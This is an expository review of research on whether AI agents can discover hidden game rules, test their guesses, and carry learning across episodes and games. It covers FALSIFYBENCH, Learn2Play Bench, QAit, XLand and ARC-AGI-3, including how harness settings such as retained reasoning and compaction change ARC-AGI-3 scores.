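The psychologist Peter Wason gave people a similar puzzle in 1960. He showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing triples of their own. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple that fitted their guess also fitted the rule.

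Proposing an example that fits one's guess is a *positive test*, and proposing one that does not is a *negative test*. Positive tests have a bad reputation because of Wason's puzzle, but Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that they can prove a guess wrong. Whether they can depends on how the guess relates to the truth, as the following cases show for the true rule "animals".

| The guess | Relation to the true rule | A test that would refute it |
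|---|---|---|
| "Vertebrates" | Too narrow | An ant, which lies outside the guess but fits the rule |
| "Living things" | Too broad | An oak, which lies inside the guess but does not fit the rule |
| "Things that live in water" | Overlaps | A sparrow (outside the guess, fits) or seaweed (inside, does not fit) |

When a guess is too narrow, only a negative test can refute it, and only if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, as it would be for a hammer here, the result fits the guess and the player still can't tell whether it is right.

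*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's puzzle into a benchmark for language models. It replaces the numbers with words, because models have probably read about the original puzzle. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a broader one, such as animals. On each turn it either names three new items, along with the guess it is testing, or offers a final answer. A second copy of the same model gives feedback on whether the items fit the broader category. A wrong answer does not end the game, but the player has only 20 turns.

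GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, finding the rule in 75 of 100 games. Models trained to reason before answering generally did better than the others, but the smallest did not, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12 games. Models without such training won between 33% and 41% of games, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models that used more positive tests tended to win less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

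Differences in general ability between models don't seem to fully explain this. When Bertolazzi and colleagues compared individual games and allowed for which model was playing, games with more positive tests were still much more likely to end in failure. Mistakes by the copy that gave the answers made no clear difference. The benchmark starts players off with guesses that are too narrow, which is where negative tests matter most, so the finding does not mean that an agent should always try to prove itself wrong.

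*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, an earlier study, tested whether models could infer hidden rules added to chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. Models that reasoned step by step often did worse than models that did not.

Some of the failures in FALSIFYBENCH were unrelated to how the models chose tests. In the games they lost, the models more often guessed categories that overlapped with the true one but neither contained it nor fell inside it. They also guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the surface form of the words in 92% of the games it lost. Tests can only help an agent choose between rules it has thought of, so an agent that never considers the right rule can choose sensible tests and still fail to find it. All these models now have stronger successors, so their scores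 are a weaker guide to current systems than the pattern of their mistakes.

### Stating a rule and skipping the test

FALSIFYBENCH makes the player write down a guess with every test, but an ordinary game does not require an agent to test anything. Aioanei and colleagues studied 50 plays in which their model had got stuck on a level of ARC-AGI-3, using other AI models to read the plays alongside the games' source code. The player stated a rule in all 50 plays. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11, tested it partly in 25, and did not test it in 14. In 32 plays, it kept using its rule after seeing evidence against it.

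The count of tests is unreliable. A second, blind reading of 32 of the plays found a proper test in 21 of them, where the original reading had found 8. The two readings used different standards for what counted as a test, for instance whether announcing "let me test" and pressing a key was enough. The plays were also deliberately selected from failures. The numbers therefore support the claim that this model sometimes acts on untested rules, but they don't show how often.

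Individual plays give clearer evidence. In a game called LS20, the player must take a key to a goal, which opens only if the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on a white plus turns the key. In one play, the model stepped on the plus, saw a flash that signalled a match, and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened. This did not test the model's conclusion, because the goal would also have opened if the model had been right. On the next level the key needs three turns, and a player who thinks the plus is something to collect has no reason to step on it again. The model corrected itself several replies later.

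After the key first turned, half of the 18 recorded human players stepped on the plus again before entering the goal, even though this undid the match. Whatever their reason, this let them see a second time what the plus does. The model went back to the plus in one of four comparable plays, but four plays are too few to compare rates.

An agent can also wrongly treat a win as confirmation of the rules it has worked out. In another game, the model wrote that completing level 3 had validated its table of how liquids pour, including pours to the left, but its winning plan had not used a left pour. Li, Qiu and colleagues guard against this in Learn2Play Bench, which gives agents several attempts at each game. They judge whether an agent has found the rule separately from its score.

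To see whether telling the model to test more would help, Aioanei and colleagues returned to points where it had misread evidence it already had, and added five sentences advising it to check. The advice did not improve the model's next step, but stating the fact it had missed did. At one point, where the model had copied a single cell wrongly, none of 16 replies took the right step when given the advice, compared with 8 of 16 when given the fact.

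The researchers also trained the model on 736 rewritten replies that all included checks. It then tested 82% of its stated rules against the game's record, up from 18%. However, on 30 games kept out of training, it completed 55 levels, while the untrained version completed 141. Its typical reply had become more than three times as long, and each game had a limit of 48 minutes. Because every training example contained a check, the model could not learn when a check is worth the time. Each version was run only once, and other habits changed along with the checking, so the experiment does not prove that the checks caused the decline. It does suggest that agents need to learn which experiments to skip, such as those whose result would be the same under every rule they are considering, or would not change their next move.

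## Does learning carry over to the next attempt and the next game?

An agent can carry its experience forward in its prompt, as notes or a record of earlier episodes, or in its weights, by training on some games before it plays others. Learn2Play Bench, the set of 20 text games with odd hidden rules, tests whether notes and records help from one episode to the next. To test whether training helps on new games, researchers compare an agent's scores on its training games with its scores on held-out ones.

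### Four measures of improvement

In Learn2Play Bench, an agent plays most games for five episodes in a row and the five hardest games for ten. It does this three times per game, and each of these runs starts with no memory of the others. Li, Qiu and colleagues divide each score by a reference score for the game and multiply by 100. In 14 games the reference is the best possible score. In the other six it is an estimate or a value that may not be the maximum. They then compute four measures:

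- *Max* is the highest score in a run, averaged over the three runs.
- *Mean* is the average score over all episodes.
- *Learning Gain* is the average of the last few scores minus the average of the first few, where "few" means two in a five-episode game and three in a ten-episode game.
- *Learning Slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 45, 50 and 60 in five episodes. Its Max is 60 and its Mean is 41. Its Learning Gain is $(50+60)/2 - (20+30)/2 = 30$. For the slope, each score is multiplied by its distance from the middle episode:

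$$\text{Learning Slope} = \frac{(-2)(20) + (-1)(30) + (0)(45) + (1)(50) + (2)(60)}{4+1+0+1+4} = \frac{100}{10} = 10$$

An agent that scored 60 in every episode would have the same Max but no gain and no slope. It might have understood the game immediately or found a mediocre strategy and stuck to it. Readers therefore need to consider peak scores and improvement together.

### Which models improve

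The table shows some of the eleven models that Li, Qiu and colleagues ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness designed for programming. The five hardest games count for half of each number in the table.

| Model | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
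| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Qwen's Learning Gain was 2.2 points above that of Opus 5.5, which is too small a lead to mean much because the standard deviation between runs was about 4 points for both models. An agent that starts low also has more room to improve.

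The improvement across episodes was not due to later episodes being easier. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested agents that forgot each episode before starting the next. If later episodes were easier, these agents would have improved too, but their Learning Gains were −5.1 with Opus 5, 0.3 with Kimi K3 and −0.1 with GPT-5 Mini.

An agent can improve its score without learning any new rules. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and must discover which combinations are dangerous. In one run, Opus 5 correctly listed the relevant taboos but gave each guest the first safe room, leaving no safe room for the last. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

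### The best human and the average human

The best human result, 84.3, is higher than any agent's. The closest agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code (Anthropic's own harness), scored 81.8. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and Li, Qiu and colleagues calculated the best human result by averaging the highest peak score in each game, so it combines scores from different players. The average over all participants was 43.6, below every agent tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

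Choosing players by their peak score produces high peaks. An agent's Max, which is averaged over three runs, would also rise if researchers ran the agent 25 times per game and kept the best run. The selection can also exaggerate how fast people learn, since a player who starts badly and finishes with a very high score is likely to be chosen. The selected players had a Learning Slope of 7.33, compared with 2.72 for all participants.

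The same problem affects a comparison of how people and agents behave. In games that stay the same between episodes, Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much of one episode's action sequence reappeared in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for the three best human players of each game and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents did so 52 times out of 238. This suggests that strong human players vary their strategy more. But these players were chosen for their high scores, and some of the agents had no memory between episodes, so those agents could not deliberately try something different.

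### Complete records or short lessons

An agent with a limited prompt length can keep either the full record of earlier episodes or only a summary of what it learned. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared several methods using the same models. Reflexion has the model write down lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank collects short reusable lessons from successes and failures. EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a small program that tracks the state of the game. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures, but only from successful episodes.

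| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, Max | Kimi K3, Learning Gain | Opus 5, Max | Opus 5, Learning Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Full record | 63.3 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 11.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 14.8 | 64.8 | 11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 8.3 | 60.2 | 12.3 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 1.8 | 66.1 | 9.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 4.8 | 50.7 | 0.7 |

With Kimi K3, the full record was best on all four measures, though EvoTest tied with it on Mean. With Opus 5, EvoTest led on Max and Mean, ReasoningBank on Learning Gain, and Reflexion on Learning Slope. Averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, the full record led on every measure except Max. The evidence therefore only slightly favours keeping the full record, and the best method seems to depend on the model.

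One run shows how a summary can do harm. In GemForge, the player fuses gems to make more valuable ones. An agent using EvoTest fused jade with opal once and got worthless slag. Its rewritten prompt then told it never to fuse higher-tier gems, which ruled out combinations it had not tried. Its score rose from 46 to 81 and then stayed at 83. An agent with the full record would have seen that the rule rested on a single failure, but it could still make the same mistake. In another run, using OpenCode and no such summary method, Opus 5 also concluded from a failed fusion that high-tier gems could not be combined, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

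### When the game changes between episodes

Ten of the games keep the same rule across episodes but change the instance. In Poisoner, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same, but the menu is new each episode. Li, Qiu and colleagues also ran these games with the same instance in all ten episodes to find out how much the changes matter. The table gives the Learning Slopes for both versions.

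| Model (in OpenCode) | Same instance each time | New instance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Six of the seven models learned more slowly when the instance changed between attempts. Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance repeated, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the instance changed. Remembering which moves worked, without knowing why, helps mainly when the instance repeats. All the models still improved when the instance changed, so they carried something over.

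GPT-5 Mini gives an extreme example of remembering the wrong thing. In one run of Poisoner, it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of the five episodes, although the king had rejected some dishes in that position. Opus 5 worked out a rule based on the dishes' features and applied it to new menus. In SynergyCorp, the game about getting promoted, three models each had 30 actions with the same new set of bosses in the tenth episode. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated which action would work, and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each boss's preferences again, and scored 67 and 84.

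### Memorisation in QAit

Training an agent on many games raises the same question on a larger scale, because the agent can learn either how to play or what to do in each training game. *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) introduces *QAit*, a task built with TextWorld that makes the difference easy to see. The agent explores a simulated house for up to 80 commands and then answers a question with one word. The question asks where an object is, whether an object exists, or whether an object has some attribute. Attribute questions use invented names, so to find out whether a "ghargh" is edible, the agent has to find one and try eating it.

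Yuan and colleagues provided training sets of 1, 2, 10, 100 and 500 games, and a setting that generates unlimited new games. Every agent then plays the same 500 held-out games for each type of question and map. As in other TextWorld games, the dynamics never change. Human players answered every question correctly except attribute questions in houses with random maps, where they scored 75%.

Toledo, Buys and Shock (2023), in *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments*, compared two ways of training the same kind of network on QAit. The older one, DQN, estimates how much reward each command will eventually bring and chooses the command with the highest estimate. Their replacement, REINFORCE, adjusts the probabilities of commands directly. After each episode, it changes the network's weights in the direction

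$$\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed step $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the network's forecast of that reward, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen command more likely. Commands that led to more reward than forecast become more likely, and the others less likely.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to location questions in houses with a fixed map. Guessing gives about 3%.

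| Training games | DQN, training | DQN, held-out | REINFORCE, training | REINFORCE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 12 | 100 | 17 |
| 10 | 65 | 18 | 100 | 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 19 | 99 | 79 |
| 500 | 43 | 22 | 99 | 95 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 22 | 99 | 98 |

After training on a single game, both agents answered nearly every question in that game and few in held-out games. Such a gap between training and held-out scores is the usual sign of memorisation, but it can shrink without much improvement on held-out games. DQN's gap fell from 85 points to 8 as the number of training games grew, mainly because it could no longer memorise them, while its held-out score rose by only 10 points. REINFORCE closed the gap by improving on the held-out games. With unlimited training games, it reached 74% on random maps, so part of its 98% on a fixed map probably came from knowing the layout of the house.

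A second measure can detect memorisation without held-out games. It records whether the agent had gathered enough information to answer, for instance by trying to eat the ghargh. DQN, trained on one game, answered every attribute question in that game correctly but had an information score of 5%, so it had learned the answers without checking them. On held-out games it answered 50% correctly, the same as guessing between yes and no. REINFORCE did no better on these questions, even when trained on unlimited games. Attribute questions are the part of QAit most like a hidden-rule test, because the agent has to run an experiment, and they were the part that did not improve with training on more games.

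The best language models now finish the TextWorld games in TALES without practice, but QAit's design is still useful because it varies only the number of training games and keeps the test the same.

### How many levels are enough?

In arcade games, too, performance on unseen levels depends on how many levels the agent trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, which use pictures instead of text, with between 100 and 100,000 levels per game. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Beyond a certain point, more levels also improved the training score in many games. An agent that learns a general skill on some levels can use it on others, so the extra levels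 help it instead of giving it more to memorise.

In another experiment, the agent played the training levels in a fixed order and advanced only when it completed one, much as in older Atari benchmarks. It became competent at the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues call its training scores an "illusion of meaningful progress" because a test with the levels in shuffled order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

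Procgen and QAit test agents on unseen versions of games they have practised. Transfer to a different game is harder. In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018), researchers trained an agent on five of six text games and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each game. Training on the other five games had hardly any effect on performance in the sixth. The games shared little besides their format. Only 34% of the words in one game also occurred in the others, and an action that earned reward in one game could be a bad choice in another.

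### XLand: hundreds of thousands of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used far more than five games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They introduced XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and each player's goal. A goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow sphere while the opponent is not holding it". The agent receives its goal in coded form and sees the world through a camera.

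Stooke and colleagues trained one agent on about 700,000 games, choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. They kept the test games out of training, along with worlds and games too similar to them. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and in every one that a person could solve, but this required meeting the goal for only a moment. A stricter measure compares the agent's score with that of the best mixture of their trained agents for each goal. The agent's median score was 112% of that reference, and it reached at least 82% in nine tasks out of ten.

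The agent also played Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek, which were not in its training. Its skills seem to be general habits rather than plans for each game. In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, holding a purple sphere counters an opponent who holds a yellow one. The agent earned the reward by stealing the opponent's yellow sphere instead of looking for the purple one.

XLand mostly varies goals and landscapes, while the physics, controls and tools are the same in every game. Its results are therefore strong evidence that agents generalise to new goals they are told, but weaker evidence that they generalise to new dynamics.

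### An agent trained to learn within a game

DeepMind's next version of XLand changed the dynamics as well. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the company's Adaptive Agents Team added *production rules*, which might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two touch. The rules differ from task to task. The program can show them to the agent, hide them completely or hide only a part, such as one of the objects, so some tasks are stated-rule tests and others are hidden-rule tests.

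The agent, AdA, plays each task several times. Its memory lasts from one attempt to the next and is erased before a new task. In training, the team gave it between one and six attempts per task and updated its weights to collect more reward. This favours exploring early, when the information can still help in later attempts. During the test, the weights stay fixed, so any improvement within a task comes from memory. AdA learned in training how to learn during a game. Learn2Play Bench tests for this ability in language models that may have had no such training.

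AdA improved with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA and human players both improved with practice, at about the same rate. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. In one task, some pairs of objects vanish when combined. AdA tried combinations until it found the right one, then repeated it more efficiently in later attempts.

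The number of training tasks again mattered. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on the held-out tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of two networks benefited more, which suggests that a big network can overfit even 200 million tasks.

The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were only new combinations of familiar parts. One of the handwritten tasks required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA could not solve it, although people could.

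### Language models trained on games

XLand's agents started without any knowledge of language. More recent work starts from a pretrained language model and trains it further with RL, usually on far fewer games. *CAST* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three games, including Minesweeper, and used game-solving programs to help teach it turn by turn. The model's average score rose from 16.6 to 62.1 on the kind of instances it had practised. At difficulties it had not met, the score rose from 5.9 to 28.4, a gain slightly less than half as large. Standard RL that rewarded only the final result reached 44.9 on the practised kind and 19.2 at the new difficulties.

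The same researchers tested whether agents trained on one game each could transfer what they learned to ALFWorld's household chores. These agents completed 37.9% of the tasks on average, compared with 27.2% to 32.1% for agents trained on the same games by four other methods, so the training method affects transfer. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the 37.9% came from the games, because the model could already read and follow instructions before it played them.

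How well learning carries over also depends on the training game. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), researchers trained agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or a simulated web shop, and tested each agent in the other three. With one version of their model as the starting point, the agent trained in ScienceWorld ranked first in all three other environments. This may be because ScienceWorld has the most varied tasks of the four, but the ranking alone is not enough to confirm it. An agent trained in ALFWorld came last of three in both the web shop and ScienceWorld.

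*Odysseus* (2026) describes a model that processes both images and text, trained on five levels of the video game Super Mario Land and tested on the five remaining levels and on entirely different games. The paper reports signs of generalisation in both cases. The other games are the harder test because the unseen levels have the same mechanics and visual style as the training levels.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 tasks drawn as grids of text symbols, including puzzles, arcade games and survival games. After 100 updates of its weights, the model did better on new random seeds of those tasks and on reasoning problems that are not games. As in Procgen, new seeds only produce new instances of the same games, so the improvement on them does not show that the model can play a game it has never practised.

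*GIFT* (2026) criticises earlier work of this kind for using too little variety of games and for doing too little analysis of training on several tasks at once. GlyphBench could help address both problems because its 303 standard tasks share an interface and a score range. Researchers could train a model on 1, 10, 100 or 200 of them and test each version on the same remaining games, as Yuan and colleagues did with houses in QAit. If the held-out scores rose with the number of training games, as they did for REINFORCE and for AdA, that would be much better evidence of transfer than an improvement on new seeds.

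## How much of a score comes from the model and how much from the setup around it?

A language model cannot act in a game directly, so it plays through a program called a harness. The harness turns the state of the game into text or an image, sends it to the model, extracts an action from the reply, and controls how much of the earlier play the model sees on its next turn. These design choices can change a score considerably. On Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in one harness and 81.8 in another. The difference is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

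### Games without words

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, which has 135 games that contain no language. The board is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the board, sometimes after a short animation, and takes one action. Each game offers some of seven possible actions, which are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves while the player is thinking.

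Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers assume only what they call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also keep each game's real title secret, because it might hint at the goal, and use a four-character code such as LS20 instead.

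Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player may pass by luck, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. In LS20, random play wins the tutorial once in 355 attempts, while the foundation's general limit for random wins was one in 10,000.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55, the *semi-private* set, are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on public and hidden sets are not comparable.

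### How actions become a score

The foundation measures efficiency as well as success. Its measure, relative human action efficiency or RHAE, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a person needed. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the agent's count. The score for a completed level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

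and an uncompleted level scores 0. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. If the agent completes $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a very efficient agent from scoring more than the weighted share of levels it completed. The final score is the average over all games.

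Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and an agent clears three of them in 10, 20 and 40 actions.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.6875 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 11.25%. If it had matched the human baseline on the three levels it finished, it would have scored 40%. It lost 60 percentage points on the two levels it never finished and nearly 29 by being slow on the others. Without the squaring, it would have scored 18.3%.

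On the official leaderboard, the foundation also stops an agent that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. A level completed within this limit scores at least 4%, since $(1/5)^2 = 0.04$. The limit saves money on runs that would score almost nothing.

The formula printed in the foundation's paper differs slightly from the one above. It caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 1.3225. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 115%. The difference can change a score when an agent beats the baseline. If an agent took 5 actions on each of the first four levels above and 20 on the last, the printed formula would give 96.5% and the documented one 85%. The agent that scored 11.25% would get the same score under both formulas because it never beat the baseline.

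RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason at length or run code between moves without lowering its score. A harness that helps a model think before it acts can therefore raise RHAE even if the model would have won without it.

### What 100% means for people

To set the baselines, the foundation had about ten members of the public play each game once, without instructions. For each level, it ranks the players who completed it by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. It first used the second-best player, but in April 2026 it switched to the median and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that one level's outcome had depended on a lucky early choice, and that a player far ahead on every level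 but one could still end below 100%.

The ARC Prize Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In its figures for the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

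A commenter on the forum LessWrong, momom2, says the contrast between "100%" for people and less than 1% for AI comes from the metric, which defines the human score as 100%. This criticism of the headline is fair, since a typical person would not score 100%. The commenter also objects that the metric cannot measure superhuman play. The cap on scores does hide most of it, but the foundation also publishes action counts, which show that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

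### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A small neural network had scored 12.58% the previous summer, in a preview competition with three hidden games. It used no language, but learned which actions changed the picture and tried those. Language models then improved quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8% in July and Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2% later that month (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

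ARC Prize's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, opens with two scores for the model, one from each of two setups. The *standard harness* is the same for all providers. It gives the model no tools and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It carries the model's reply into the next prompt, so the model can leave itself notes, but discards its private reasoning. The *provider adapter* uses the provider's own methods for keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing a conversation that has become too long.

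The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. The last three rows of the table give the figures from those results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
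| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

Scores in the standard column rose from 0.5% to 81.2% without tools or special memory, so better models must account for most of the rise. The adapter adds 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, which also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of Argon in the standard harness, but that is not evidence that it plays unfamiliar games better than Argon does with its memory intact.

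Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's score. Three days after the Astra announcement, the news site The Next Web ran an article by Constantin (2026) that credited only the harness in its headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points, but with the standard harness Astra still scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. With settings similar to those behind Astra's 99.9%, Sol scored far lower, even on the easier public games.

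### What the model forgets between moves

OpenAI looked into those settings in July, because its researchers could not understand why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics performed so poorly on puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness.

A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. On its next turn, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past actions and any brief notes it had left, but not the plan or guess behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation.

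The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell this leaves room for about 40 boards. By the fifth level of a game, the model may no longer see the first-level moves from which it learned what a key does. With *compaction*, the model instead summarises the conversation when it grows too long and continues from the summary. The summary can be wrong. In Learn2Play Bench, for example, an agent's own notes included a mistaken rule against fusing good gems.

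With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI reports the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

ARC Prize reports GPT-6 Astra's score and total cost at different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The results support the idea that the standard harness makes a model repeat its thinking.

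| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, provider adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |

In the standard harness, the model scores 24 points higher when it thinks harder. With the adapter, the setting hardly matters, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Thinking harder probably helps in the standard harness because the model doesn't have its earlier thoughts, so it has to reconstruct the game's rules on every move, and it does this better when it thinks for longer. It also wins in fewer moves when it thinks harder, which is why the highest setting costs the least.

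A rough calculation suggests that Claude Opus 5 was still ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but that the two settings explain much of the gap. If they had also multiplied Sol's official 7.8% by 2.9, Sol would have reached about 22%, against Opus 5's official 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 30.2% with OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol, but OpenAI measured its figure on the easier public games, which the official leaderboard excludes. The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebraic notation, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

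### Can the model see the board?

A model may also lose because it misreads a grid of 4,096 coloured cells. Five ARC-AGI-3 games that Battleday and colleagues rebuilt as strings provide some evidence for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of the rebuilt games, but had scored 0.4% on the official leaderboard in March.

The two results differ in more than the input format. The official score comes from hidden games, which are harder than the public ones. A short string also leaves room for a much longer history in the prompt, so the model loses less information about earlier moves. And whoever writes the string decides what counts as an object. On the grid, the player must first notice that a particular cluster of cells is one thing and that a flickering bar at the edge is another, whereas the string already gives each its own symbol. The port therefore removes part of the work of forming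 a model of the game, which ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the rules of these five games were too difficult for Gemini to discover.

The foundation drew the opposite conclusion about perception from an experiment with harnesses. It had researchers build general harnesses while they could see only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. The best known, from Duke University, keeps the whole game history outside the prompt and lets the model write Python code to search and transform it. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35 it scored 0.0% both times. Since the model could solve TR87 through the same interface, the foundation reasoned that neither the content of the frames nor the format can be holding models back.

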